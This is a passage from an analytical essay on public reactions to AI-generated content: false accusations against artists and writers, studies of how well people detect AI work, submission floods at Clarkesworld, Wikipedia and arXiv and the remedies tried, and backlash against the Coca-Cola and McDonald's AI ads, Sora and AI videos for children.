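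Moran offered to send the original Photoshop file, which would have shown how the picture developed. According to Futurism, a moderator replied "I don't believe you" and added that even if Moran had painted it, the design was so obviously AI-like "that it doesn't matter". By that reasoning, a human artist can break a rule against AI by painting in a style that AI generators have copied. Another r/Art moderator told Vice that the forum had nothing against AI art as such, but banned it because people could make it so quickly that it would soon take over.

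Similar cases followed. In June 2024, the artist Johanna Tarkela was upset that people were spreading a detection site's verdict "as a fact" after she had spent decades on her craft (quoted in Willison, 2024). Players of *Dungeons & Dragons* accused the game's publisher of using AI for a promotional picture that Katerina Ladon had made, according to Creative Bloq's *This artist shouldn’t have to prove that her Dungeons and Dragons art is real*. Ladon called the "witch hunt" sickening.

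The clothing company The Yetee published an artist's sketches after customers suspected that two of its designs were AI-generated. In the company's *An Open Letter About Our Artwork and AI*, the artist, who works as Thanuki, writes that critics cited the variety of styles in Thanuki's work as evidence and even used the artist's public opposition to AI against Thanuki.

A prank in May 2026 shows how people find evidence for what they already believe. An X user posted a real Monet painting, said that AI had generated it in Monet's style, and asked for a detailed account of why it was inferior to a real one. The post had seven million views and thousands of people replied, according to Creative Bloq's *How an 'AI' Monet painting fooled 7M people*. They complained that the picture had no canvas weave, no coherent composition and none of "the mess of humanity". The user had asked for faults, and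 people who recognised the painting may not have replied, so the thread doesn't show how many people the prank would fool. But it resembles Raj and colleagues' experiment with the prize-winning stories, in which a false label alone lowered readers' ratings.

### How well people recognise AI-generated work

Recent tests suggest that people now suspect AI too readily in images and too rarely in text. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, 1,800 participants judged political images from social media, half AI-generated and half real photographs. They called 59% of the images AI-generated, and were right about 82% of the AI images but only 64% of the photographs. Older adults did worse than younger ones, but the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026 found that young people were too confident about spotting AI images, according to Dozier (2026).

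*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) examines r/RealOrAI, a subreddit where members judge together whether a picture, video or recording is real. Some members post items whose origin they already know, as a challenge. After 12 hours, a bot estimates the commenters' overall opinion and then publishes the answer. The community was right in 72.3% of 285 such cases. It called 55 of the 166 real items AI-generated and missed 24 of the 119 AI items.

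Over the year that Elmas studied, the odds that the community would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. It also seemed to catch AI items more often, so its overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Members had apparently become more willing to answer "AI" without getting better at telling AI items from real ones. These error rates may not apply to an ordinary feed, since members probably choose challenges that are hard to judge and many never supply the answer.

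Of the comments that gave reasons, 70% mentioned visible or audible features such as hands, lighting or text, while only 4% tried to trace the item to its source. Finding the photographer's original post is much better evidence than a strange-looking hand, but it takes longer.

Readers of text tend to assume that a person wrote it. In the LinkedIn experiment by Joos and colleagues, participants identified 67% of the human posts but only 43% of the AI-altered ones. The three tests compare as follows:

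| What people judged | AI work they called AI | Human work they called AI |
|---|---|---|
| Political images | 82% | 36% |
| Items on r/RealOrAI | 80% | 33% |
| LinkedIn posts | 43% | 22% |

Participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) couldn't distinguish AI-written news from human-written news either, although those with expertise in the subject did better. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 39% of people who read unlabeled AI-written policy arguments thought a human had written them, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

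Even these readers may have been more suspicious than usual, because the researchers asked them who the author was. According to research reported by Dolan (2026), people who aren't asked assume that a human wrote a message, though they judge the sender harshly once they learn that AI wrote it. False accusations should therefore be most common where people are already looking for AI, such as in art forums.

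### How often an accusation hits a person

Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts, 200 of them AI-generated, and its readers flag 70% of the AI posts and 15% of the human ones (these numbers are invented). They would make 140 correct accusations and 120 wrong ones, so 46% of their accusations would be against human authors. They would still judge 820 of the 1,000 posts correctly, so they could truthfully say that they are usually right.

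The share of wrong accusations depends heavily on how much AI-generated content the forum contains, even if the readers' skill stays the same:

| AI posts in 1,000 | Correct accusations | Wrong accusations | Share that hit a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 135 | 66% |
| 200 | 140 | 120 | 46% |
| 500 | 350 | 75 | 18% |

Accusations are therefore most likely to be wrong on a forum that bans AI art and removes most of it. They also become less reliable as AI improves. If the readers in the original example caught only 40% of the 200 AI posts, they would make 80 correct accusations and still make 120 wrong ones, so 60% of their accusations would be wrong. If 20% of a feed were AI-generated and readers made errors at the rates found in the test with political images, about 64% of accusations would be against real photographs.

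Online, it takes only one suspicious reader to make an accusation, whereas the example treats readers as a group that reaches one verdict per post. If each reader of a human-made picture independently had a 1% chance of calling it AI-generated, a picture with 100 readers would have a 63% chance of at least one accusation, and a picture with 500 readers would have a chance of over 99%. This may explain the experience of the YouTuber Benn Jordan, who writes in *Not Everything is AI Art* that every one of his videos in the past couple of years has drawn comments shaming him for using AI artwork. Later commenters can also see the first accusation and join in, so a few doubts can turn into a pile-on.

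Some people are probably more exposed than others to accusations of using AI. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an AI detector that OpenAI built for its old GPT-2 model flagged more Reddit posts from autism forums than from other subreddits. Newer detectors may not share this fault, and not everyone who posts in an autism forum is autistic. Courquet-Lesaulnier's opinion essay *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It* (2026) argues that accusations fall harder on successful Black writers, but testing that would require counting accusations against comparable writers.

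According to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), some video game artists report that their companies force them to use AI tools, though artists in general risk their reputations by using them.

### Proving that a person made it

Authors can lose book contracts over disputed accusations of AI use. In March 2026, the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and stopped selling it in Britain, after readers on social media said AI had written most of it. Pangram estimated that about 78% of the book was AI-generated. Ballard denies writing with AI and says an editor used it on an earlier, self-published version. This account comes from *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a *WIRED* report.

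*You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the case of Jerry Falade, whose agents withdrew his debut crime novel after it had attracted an offer reported at more than two million dollars. People who had read the manuscript thought it sounded like AI, and the agents could no longer establish how he had written it. Falade says he is innocent. The accusation has not been proven false, but he has no accepted way to settle the matter.

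Several companies sell software that records a writer's typing and revisions. Pangram's Max Spero notes that a person can type out a chatbot's text word for word, or use a program that imitates typing, according to 凤凰网. Writers also switch between documents and dictate notes on their phones, so an honest record may have gaps. Researchers, at least, have official procedures for handling accusations. In September 2026, Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, that concerned alleged signs of AI use in a book, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

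In China, artists who draw anime-style characters on commission and are accused of using AI may face an AI duidu, or drawing bet, a test their own community invented. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had taken part in one. The accuser and the artist each deposit a stake with an intermediary, commonly two or three times the artist's usual price. The artist then draws a new picture on a livestream, usually for about two hours. The accuser often chooses the subject, which the artist learns only once the stream has begun. Afterwards, recognised artists and experienced buyers vote on whether AI made the disputed picture, and the winner takes the money.

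The buyers worried mainly that artists might misrepresent the time and effort they had put in, and less about the technology itself. This is a simple example of the origin explanation, because the buyers pay extra for human labour. In one vote, 157 of 202 people decided that the artist had used AI.

But a livestream only tests whether the artist can draw something similar now. A skilled artist who used AI to save time could pass, and a nervous one who had drawn every line could fail. One accused artist, who had already worked a full day, drew for four hours while viewers mocked the drawing, and lost. The community tends to treat refusing the bet as an admission of guilt. Posting a video of the drawing process can make things worse, because viewers look for missing steps and know that AI can now fake such videos.

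The interviewees reported ten wins for the accuser, eight cancelled bets, two still in progress and no wins for the artist. Only three of the 17 interviewees had been on the accused side, so Shen and colleagues may have missed some artists' victories. One interviewee guessed that ten or twenty artists in total had cleared their names this way. Another thought that accusers rarely challenge artists whose work has no visible problems, which would also make artists' victories rare.

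Most interviewees still considered the bets worthwhile as a deterrent, but people who lose can be blacklisted and ridiculed, and some delete their accounts. One accused artist, whose bet never took place, reported the online abuse that followed to the police, who opened a case. Shen and colleagues found that the community worked hard to catch artists who used AI but had few ways to restore the reputation of anyone it wrongly accused.

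## What the volume does to editors, moderators and reviewers

People who accuse artists of using AI can choose which pictures to inspect, but the editor of a magazine that accepts stories from anyone has to consider every one, because any of them might be worth publishing. No recommender system filters out unwanted stories, so each extra submission takes some of the editor's time, even if it is as good as the rest. Records of submission queues like this are therefore the most direct evidence of the effects of volume.

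### Clarkesworld's queue

Clarkesworld is a science fiction magazine that accepts stories from unknown writers. It pays 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words, according to Willison (2023), so a sale brings in between $120 and $2,640. Clarke (2023), in *A Concerning Trend*, wrote that spam had been increasing since the early days of the pandemic. Neil Clarke, the magazine's editor, mostly caught people reworking published stories to look original, and saw about 10 such cases a month, as Newser reported. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of bans rose quickly:

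| Period | Submissions that led to a ban |
|---|---|
| Each month up to October 2022 | under 20 |
| December 2022 | 50 |
| January 2023 | about 115 |
| 1 to mid-February 2023 | nearly 350 |
| 1 to 20 February 2023 | about 500 |

*One path for science fiction submissions?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) published the first four figures, which are a reader's estimates from Clarke's chart. The reader thought the chart showed all submissions to the magazine, but it shows bans. Clarkesworld typically received about 1,100 submissions a month, according to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions*. The last figure is Clarke's count of machine-written stories. In a news report reposted on RallyPoint, he says the magazine closed submissions around noon on 20 February, after receiving 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month.

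At the usual rate, Clarkesworld would have received about 730 stories in 20 days. People were therefore sending about as many as ever, and the machine-written stories were additional. The total of 1,200 already exceeded that of a normal month. Clarke feared that it would reach double the normal number by the end of February, which would have taken another 1,000 stories in eight days. That would have happened only if submissions kept accelerating.

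The machine-written stories weren't hard to recognise. Clarke told Kotaku that they were "formulaic and of poor quality", and he described rejecting them and banning their senders as simple. The problem was how fast their number was growing. If an editor needed two minutes to dismiss each one (an invented figure), 500 would take about 17 hours. If better models raised that to ten minutes each, they would take about 83 hours. Clarke expected detection to become harder, and Adelaide Fan Review's *Problems at Clarkesworld* (2023) quotes him admitting that some of the rejected stories may have been cases where "we simply erred on the side of caution".

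Clarke told Fortune (2023) that the senders had "absolutely no hope" of selling him such stories, but they sent them because websites were promoting writing with a chatbot as an easy side income. Other editors told him that magazines that paid well and accepted submissions year-round got more of this spam. The prospect of payment seems to have attracted the spam, as Facebook's bonuses attracted pictures like Shrimp Jesus.

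Clarkesworld reopened in mid-March 2023 with a kind of spam filter, which Clarke won't describe in detail so that spammers can't learn to evade it. The filter moves suspicious stories to the end of the queue, where the editors still read them because it can make mistakes. By October 2024 Clarke had banned thousands of spammers and was sharing the filter with *Asimov's*, another science fiction magazine, according to Chicago Review of Books (2024). He said the deluge was "different now", but it had not stopped, and *Uncanny Magazine* had recently received a flood too. Clarke had expected the problem to continue. In Marketplace's *What happens when robots write sci-fi?*, he compared himself to people who work on spam filters or credit card fraud, who never win but have to live with the problem.

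The magazine's readers saw none of the 500 stories. Clarkesworld's records show that a high volume of submissions takes up an editor's time and makes writers wait, but not whether a similar volume would irritate an audience. The same is true of the other queues below, except where editors, moderators or reviewers fail to catch AI-generated material.

### Volunteers on Reddit and Wikipedia

Reddit's volunteer moderators don't have to read everything, since members report bad posts and simple programs catch others. In *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 of these moderators in the summer of 2023, who together moderated more than 100 subreddits, the largest with over 32 million subscribers. The researchers approached only communities that restricted AI-generated content, so the moderators could be expected to dislike it. Ten said it defeated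 the purpose of a place where people share what people have made. Nine said it wasn't good enough. Eight had seen people use it maliciously, such as for spam or disguised advertising.

Only three moderators said that AI had added to their workload. One of them moderates r/AskHistorians, where members expect long, well-researched answers, and said that AI-generated posts take very little time to submit but are "a lot slower for people to assess", because someone has to read each one to the end. Moderators also feared banning an innocent person, so they might watch a suspicious account for a while before acting. Six pasted posts into detection websites, but none relied fully on the results. One moderator found that a detector flagged every poem as AI-generated.

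These interviews are weaker evidence for the volume explanation than Clarkesworld's figures. Seven of the 15 moderators said they saw less AI-generated content after their communities made rules about it, and a moderator of r/CryptoCurrency thought the problem had calmed down since early 2023. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where people explain difficult subjects simply, said AI posts were far from the most common reason for removals but were still the most threatening. For these moderators, the burden was often the time and care each post required rather than the number of posts.

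Communities kept making rules after the interviews. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) compared the rules of about 228,000 subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024 in *AI Rules?*. The number with a rule about AI more than doubled, but only to 1.2% of the total. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, 17% had one. Where the rules gave a reason, it was most often quality or authenticity, which fits the quality and origin explanations. But moderators write rules to persuade the people who post, so they may leave out their own workload.

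The amount of AI text on Reddit has probably grown since then. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of what members of that subreddit write about managing their time, used the Pangram detector to check 100 random posts of more than 50 words from each year from 2020 to 2025. Pangram flagged none from 2020 to 2023, 6 from 2024 and 21 from 2025. Because the sample is small, the true share for 2025 could be anywhere from 14% to 30%. Pangram classified 7 of the 21 as a mixture of human and AI text, so some members may have used a chatbot to tidy up accounts of their own lives. Lloyd and colleagues found that support communities like this one are less likely than others to have AI rules.

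Sarah Gilbert, a researcher who also moderates r/AskHistorians, thinks that volunteers keep much AI-generated content from reaching readers. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, puts AI's share of content at about 5% on Reddit and Wikipedia and as much as 40% on LinkedIn, which has no volunteers of this kind. Volunteer moderation plausibly explains part of the gap, but LinkedIn users also have more to gain professionally from posting often, and the 40% is close to Pangram's figure for long posts alone. The 5% for Wikipedia also seems to cover only new articles, since Princeton University researchers found that about 5% of 3,000 articles created in August 2024 were AI-generated.

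Even 5% of new articles can be a lot of work, because chatbots invent references and an editor has to search for each one to find out that it doesn't exist. One reviewer of new Wikipedia articles complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". Normally an article nominated for deletion can stay up for a week while editors discuss it. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia's editors agreed that suspected AI-generated articles could go through "speedy deletion", which skips the discussion. Typical evidence is a leftover phrase from a chatbot's reply, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or a made-up citation. Anyone who had checked the article would have removed these, so the rule targets slop in Willison's sense, text that nobody reviewed.

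Ilyas Lebleu, who founded a group of editors that cleans up AI text, called speedy deletion a "band-aid", because less obvious cases still need a week of discussion. Editors have since tried to prevent more AI text from being added. In March 2026 they banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copy-edit one's own text or translate from other Wikipedias. Since September 2026 the editing software has warned people when they paste text with hidden traces of a chatbot.

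### Research papers and office documents

The best figures on a growing queue come from arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, often before any journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that submissions meet its standards. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gave the numbers for three Septembers:

| Month | Submissions | Average growth per year since the previous row |
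|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | – |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

arXiv received about 40,300 submissions in September 2026, some 15,600 more than if they had kept growing at the earlier rate. AI probably accounts for most of the extra papers, but they aren't all slop, because AI also helps researchers analyse data and write code faster, and authors may use it if they disclose it. Each paper needs checking either way, and the September submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

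Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a relatively small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time with low-quality papers (Gault, 2026). Other authors' papers can wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv has also noticed more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of authors splitting one study into several papers. These complaints are about quality as well as volume, but a large increase in good papers would also cause delays.

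arXiv had already tightened its rules three times in a year. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review elsewhere. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to find an established one to endorse them, where an academic email address had been enough before. In May it announced a one-year ban for researchers who submit AI slop. Then on 1 October it limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time, including any that the moderators reject. Boboris called the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

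In October arXiv received 42,152 submissions, more than in any earlier month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total was 4% higher than in September, but that doesn't prove the cap failed without knowing how much submissions usually change between those months. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns submitting. If a few authors were taking up most of the moderators' time, limiting them could help the moderators even while thousands of others, each sending one paper, pushed up the total. The number of papers waiting and how long they wait would be better measures of the cap's success.

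The scientist Prachee Avasthi thinks the cap treats the wrong problem. Avasthi (2026) accepts that the load on volunteers is huge and notes that submissions in arXiv's AI category have grown more than sixfold in two years. But Avasthi argues that someone who works with AI agents may now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that the cap limits how much of that science arXiv can take in to what its moderators have time for. Avasthi wrote the essay with help from Anthropic's chatbot Claude and disclosed this at the top. The objection depends on the extra papers being worth having, which arXiv disputes for many of them. Even if they are, somebody has to check them, so better papers alone wouldn't clear the queue.

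Office workers can't easily ignore what colleagues send them either. In September 2025, *Harvard Business Review* published a survey of 1,150 full-time American employees by researchers from Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers. The researchers asked about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. About 40% of respondents said they had received some in the past month, and they estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month per affected employee. These are estimates from memory, and recipients had to guess whether AI was involved. Workslop is bad by definition, so the survey can't show whether people would have minded the same number of good documents. It also didn't compare workslop with useless memos that people wrote themselves. BetterUp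 benefits if employers worry about how their staff use AI.

### Who pays for each remedy

Gatekeepers can protect their time in several ways, but honest contributors often bear part of the cost:

| Remedy | Cost to the spammer | Cost to an honest newcomer | Effect on the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the queue | Can't submit | Can't submit either | No new work until it reopens |
| Limiting submissions per person | Needs more accounts or co-authors | Little, if they have only one piece | Less work from repeat submitters |
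| Charging a fee | A payment for every attempt | The same payment, perhaps harder to afford | Less work if spammers give up |
| Checking identity | Harder to return after a ban | Has to find a contact or prove who they are | Less work, but somebody has to do the checks |
| Filter that moves pieces to the end | A slower rejection | A longer wait if wrongly flagged | As much to read, in a better order |
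| Filter that removes pieces | Nobody reads the piece | The same, if wrongly flagged | Much less to read |

Closing submissions is the bluntest remedy. Clarkesworld stayed closed for a little over three weeks, in which it would normally have received about 850 stories, so honest writers, who were the majority, lost more chances to submit than spammers did. SocArXiv, an archive for social science papers, closed only to papers about AI, apart from some empirical research on AI in society, for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explained that this was to ease the pressure on moderators. The rule kept out honest researchers who study AI, but not someone using a chatbot to write about housing. At around the same time, SocArXiv began to require authors to link an ORCID account, a permanent identifier for researchers, which takes an honest author a few minutes.

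Clarke ruled out fees because they would "sacrifice too many" legitimate authors, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a spammer believes that one machine-written story in a thousand will sell for $2,640. Each attempt is then worth $2.64, so a $1 fee wouldn't deter them. A $3 fee would, but then only honest writers would pay it. Those 700 people would have paid $2,100 in 20 days, and a writer who sent one story to 20 such magazines would pay $60 and probably be rejected by all of them.

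Limits on how much each person can submit mostly spare newcomers, who rarely have three papers ready in a month, and restrict the most productive authors, honest or not. They work only if one person can't pose as several, which is why arXiv's endorsement rule matters. But finding an endorser is harder for someone who works alone than for a doctoral student with a well-known supervisor, so that rule shifts the burden back to newcomers. A ban, like the one Stenberg introduced for bogus security reports to curl, harms honest people only if the gatekeeper misjudges them.

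Automatic filters, like accusations on art forums, can mistake human work for machine work. Suppose a filter had caught 90% of Clarkesworld's 500 machine-written stories and wrongly flagged 5% of the 700 human ones (both rates are invented). It would have flagged 450 machine-written stories and 35 human ones. If it had moved these to the end of the queue, the other 665 human writers would have heard back sooner and the 35 would have waited longest, but the editors would still have had 1,200 stories to read. If it had deleted them, the editors would have had about 40% less to read, but 35 people would have had their stories rejected unread.

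Reddit's Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rules, according to Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities by August 2026. Moderators can have it flag suspicious posts for their review or remove them automatically. The busiest moderators have the most to gain from automatic removal, but they are also the least likely to have time to hear appeals.

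## Protests against advertisers and platforms, and what changed

Unlike editors, who can reject a story before publication, viewers can object to an advertisement only after seeing it. Since 2024, they have complained loudly enough that several large companies have had to respond.

### Coca-Cola's Christmas trucks

In November 2024, Coca-Cola released an AI-made remake of "Holidays Are Coming", the Christmas commercial with red trucks that it has shown since 1995. The remake disclosed its use of AI in small text for a few seconds. Comments under the company's YouTube post were mostly negative, and a popular one called the ad "the most soulless commercial possible". Coca-Cola then hid the comments, according to MediaPost's *Not Everyone Hated That AI-Generated Coca-Cola Holiday Ad*.

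Coca-Cola released another AI-generated Christmas advert on 3 November 2025, a one-minute film in which animals watch the trucks go by and Santa is the only human character. *Coca-Cola slammed again for ‘soulless’ AI-generated Christmas ad* (Ngo, 2025) reported that many people again criticised the company for replacing human creativity with AI, and that some called for a boycott. Others looked for mistakes. According to an article on a Seton Hall University blog, the trucks gained and lost wheels between shots. The article also suggests that the reaction to the 2024 film led to the mostly animal cast.

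A small team refined more than 70,000 video clips in a month using several AI video generators, according to Creative Moment's *Coca-Cola’s effort looks decent, but are the AI grinches silenced?* (2025). Pratik Thakar, Coca-Cola's head of generative AI, insisted that human artistry remained central, especially in the music.

Creative Bloq's *Everybody's talking about the controversial Coca-Cola Christmas ad* (2025) reported that Sprout Social counted 38,752 messages about the 2025 film and more than 735,000 engagements, over twice as many as for the next most discussed Christmas campaign. On YouTube, the film had about 10,000 likes and 160,000 dislikes, according to the Seton Hall article. The dislike figure is an estimate because YouTube hides dislikes from the public.

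### What a panel of ordinary viewers thought

System1, a company that tests advertisements for their makers, asked a panel of viewers how the films made them feel. It turns the answers into a score from 1.0 to 5.9 stars, which is meant to predict how much an advertisement will help a brand grow. The 2024 remake scored 5.9, and the only negative emotion reported was contempt, from 3% of viewers. The 2025 film also scored 5.9, and most viewers described it as a charming cartoon about animals, according to System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love*.

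The protest and the test can both be accurate because they involve different people. Suppose 20 million people saw the film (an invented figure) and 3% of them, or 600,000, felt contempt. If about a quarter of those people pressed the dislike button, they would account for all 160,000 dislikes. Most of the other 19.4 million would have had no reason to write anything, so a company that judged public opinion by its comments would hear almost entirely from the 3%.

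The test doesn't show that the public is indifferent to AI in advertising, though. System1's Andrew Tindall told MediaPost that the 2024 panel had not been "clued into the fact" that AI was involved. That made it close to a blind test, in which people often like AI-made work that they would mark down if they knew its origin. System1 thought Coca-Cola was wise not to mention AI in the 2025 film. Most of the angry commenters did know AI was involved, so part of the gap between them and the panel may come from that knowledge rather than from temperament. Testing the film with and without an AI label would show how large that part is.

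System1's scores also can't go above 5.9, which both remakes received and the original human-made film received in 2023. If viewers liked the original much more than the remakes, the scores wouldn't show it. Some may not have noticed that they were watching a remake, and thirty years of affection for the trucks would carry over to any version. Vanessa Chin, also of System1, told MediaPost that Coca-Cola could have relied on the original campaign and avoided the backlash.

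In November 2026 Coca-Cola released new holiday films in the United States called "Enjoy Joy". *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (Kelly, 2026) connected the move away from AI with the backlash, and *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026), in the Spanish trade magazine Reason Why, described the company as giving up AI for that year's Christmas advertisement. The protest may have changed Coca-Cola's American advertising, but the company still used AI in Britain, where its AI-generated "Holidays Are Coming" came first in System1's 2026 ranking of Christmas advertisements, according to Retail Times' *AI takes Christmas crown but human creativity dominates System1 final Christmas rankings* (2026).

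Nine brands reached the maximum score, so first place in that ranking is less significant than it seems. Coca-Cola's film was the only one in the top ten made with generative AI, but we can't conclude much about AI advertisements in general without knowing how many of them System1 tested.

Coca-Cola's customers haven't objected to every use of AI. In 2023 people enjoyed its Create Real Magic website, which let them make pictures with AI and the company's imagery, according to the University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026). The researchers, Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee, think advertisers should use AI where it matches the purpose and theme of the advertisement. The match is clearer for a website where people play with AI than for a film about a treasured tradition. The comparison is imperfect, because AI pictures were also still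 a novelty in 2023.

### McDonald's and the most terrible time of the year

McDonald's Netherlands published a 45-second AI-generated commercial on 6 December 2025 and withdrew it three days later, according to eWeek's *McDonald’s Pulls ‘Creepy’ AI Christmas Ad After Backlash* (2025). In the commercial, Santa sits in a traffic jam and a cyclist carrying presents slips in the snow, while a well-known Christmas song plays with its lyrics changed to "the most terrible time of the year". The commercial's message is that people should hide in a McDonald's until January.

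One critic on X, whose post BNN Bloomberg (2025) reproduced, objected that the film was entirely AI-generated, looked repulsive, and was more cynical about Christmas than the Grinch. Other viewers complained about its uncanny characters and poor editing. The Washington Times (2025) reported that one viewer thought the song didn't fit the rhythm of the original. Another concluded that whenever a company uses an AI advertisement, it is telling customers that slop is good enough for them.

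The first fault was the film's origin and the second its quality, but the third, its gloomy view of the holidays, would have applied to a film with real actors too. McDonald's responded mainly to the third. It said it had meant to show the stress of the holidays but recognised that for many guests the season was "the most wonderful time of the year". On AI, it said only that the episode was "an important learning", according to The New Daily (2025). It did not say whether it would have kept a cheerful AI film or withdrawn a gloomy one with real actors, so the withdrawal doesn't show which fault mattered most.

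Melanie Bridge, who runs the production company The Sweetshop, defended the film by writing that ten people had worked on it full-time for five weeks, more hours than a traditional shoot would have taken. Her defence started another argument, though it should have helped if people dislike AI-made work because they think it takes no effort. Emlyn Davies of Bomper Studio replied that ten people was a tiny number compared with a live-action shoot, and asked about the actors and the choir who would have been in it.

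Bridge measured effort by the hours that went into the film, while Davies measured it by the people who hadn't been hired. Someone who boycotts an AI advertisement in solidarity with actors may still think it is beautifully made. This objection is a form of the origin explanation, but it is about wages rather than whether a machine can make art.

Neither dispute gives much support to the idea that the volume of AI-generated content caused the backlash. People were angry about single films, and a large brand releases only a few of those a year. However, some critics saw each new film as part of a wave. One X user who attacked the McDonald's film compared it with Coca-Cola's.

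### The short life of Sora

In September 2025 OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, including videos of the users themselves. It rose to the top of Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. On 24 March 2026 the company announced that it would shut Sora down. App and web access was to end on 26 April and developer access on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

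Protesters had objected mainly to what people could do to one another with Sora. Advocacy groups, academics and other experts warned about realistic fakes and about sexual or humiliating images made without the subjects' consent. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes these as appearing among a large amount of "less harmful" AI slop. Users also made videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures only after family estates and an actors' union complained.

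OpenAI gave reasons other than the protests for closing Sora. A spokesperson said the company was short of computing power and wanted Sora's researchers to work on simulating the physical world for robotics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The company was also putting business products ahead of experiments because of competition from Anthropic and Google, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Sora's downloads had fallen by 45% by January. Disney's deal to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI ended before any money changed hands.

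A company has reasons to talk about computing power rather than deepfakes, and the complaints may have made an expensive app less attractive to keep. But the only change that followed directly from protest was the restriction on public figures. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, reported that some civil society groups were dissatisfied even with the closure because it offered nothing to the people the videos had already harmed.

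The fall in Sora downloads is weak evidence that the public had tired of slop. Downloads count new users, so they don't show how many existing users left, and apps that many people try in the first month often lose popularity afterward. People who installed Sora had chosen to watch AI-generated videos, so learning that a machine made them is unlikely to be why they lost interest.

Closing one generator also removes much less AI video than people might expect, because its users can switch to other tools. The makers of Coca-Cola's 2025 film, for example, had used Sora alongside Google's Veo 3 and Luma AI.

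### The letter about children's videos

On 1 April 2026 the American children's advocacy group Fairplay sent a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Neal Mohan, who runs YouTube. The signatories were 135 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, and 102 experts, including the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. They argued that AI slop distorts young children's sense of reality, overwhelms their learning and hijacks their attention, according to Fairplay's *YouTube* (2026).

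The signatories demanded that YouTube label all AI-generated content, keep it off YouTube Kids (its app for children), and ban AI-generated videos made for children from the main site. They also wanted YouTube to stop recommending AI-generated videos to anyone under 18, let parents switch them off even when a child searches for them, and stop investing in their production. The last demand referred to Animaj, an AI animation studio that had just received $1 million from Google's AI Futures Fund.

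Some of the evidence was weaker than the letter implied. The 40% figure for videos recommended after preschool shows came from a single 15-minute session, and the 21% figure that Fairplay applied to all new users came from one account opened by Kapwing. Fairplay also pointed to the lack of evidence that AI slop is safe for children, which is a reason for caution but not evidence of harm. The demands for children under about five depend less on these figures, because pediatricians worry about fast, hypnotic videos regardless of exactly how many there are.

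YouTube spokesperson Boot Bullwinkle answered that YouTube Kids already limited AI-generated content to "a small set of high-quality channels" and that parents could block channels. YouTube labels videos made with its own AI tools and requires creators to disclose realistic AI content. But creators don't have to disclose AI in animated videos, as The Star's *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from 'AI slop' videos* (2026) pointed out, and many videos for small children are cartoons. YouTube said it was developing labels for YouTube Kids but gave no date. Fairplay had already pointed out in its letter that many of the children can't read.

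The two sides were partly talking about different versions of YouTube. Bullwinkle told Gioino (2026), in *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids*, that the 15 channels named in *The New York Times*' investigation were not on YouTube Kids. A toddler watching nursery rhymes on a parent's phone may well be using the main site, where the promise about high-quality channels doesn't apply.

Bullwinkle said YouTube had removed videos that broke its child safety rules. Rachel Franz, who directs Fairplay's programme for young children, called this a "Band-Aid approach" that dealt with whichever channels the press had found. She said YouTube removed 150,000 videos after the Elsagate scandal in 2017, so it could act on a large scale when it wanted to.

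Franz also called AI videos "an escalation" of problems YouTube already had, such as a design that keeps children watching. If that is right, banning AI-generated videos would leave many equally mesmerising human-made ones. The signatories object to the quality and volume of AI videos, but the ban they seek would cover all of them, including a careful animated science lesson. A platform could, however, apply such a blunt rule without judging the quality of each cartoon.

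### What the platforms changed

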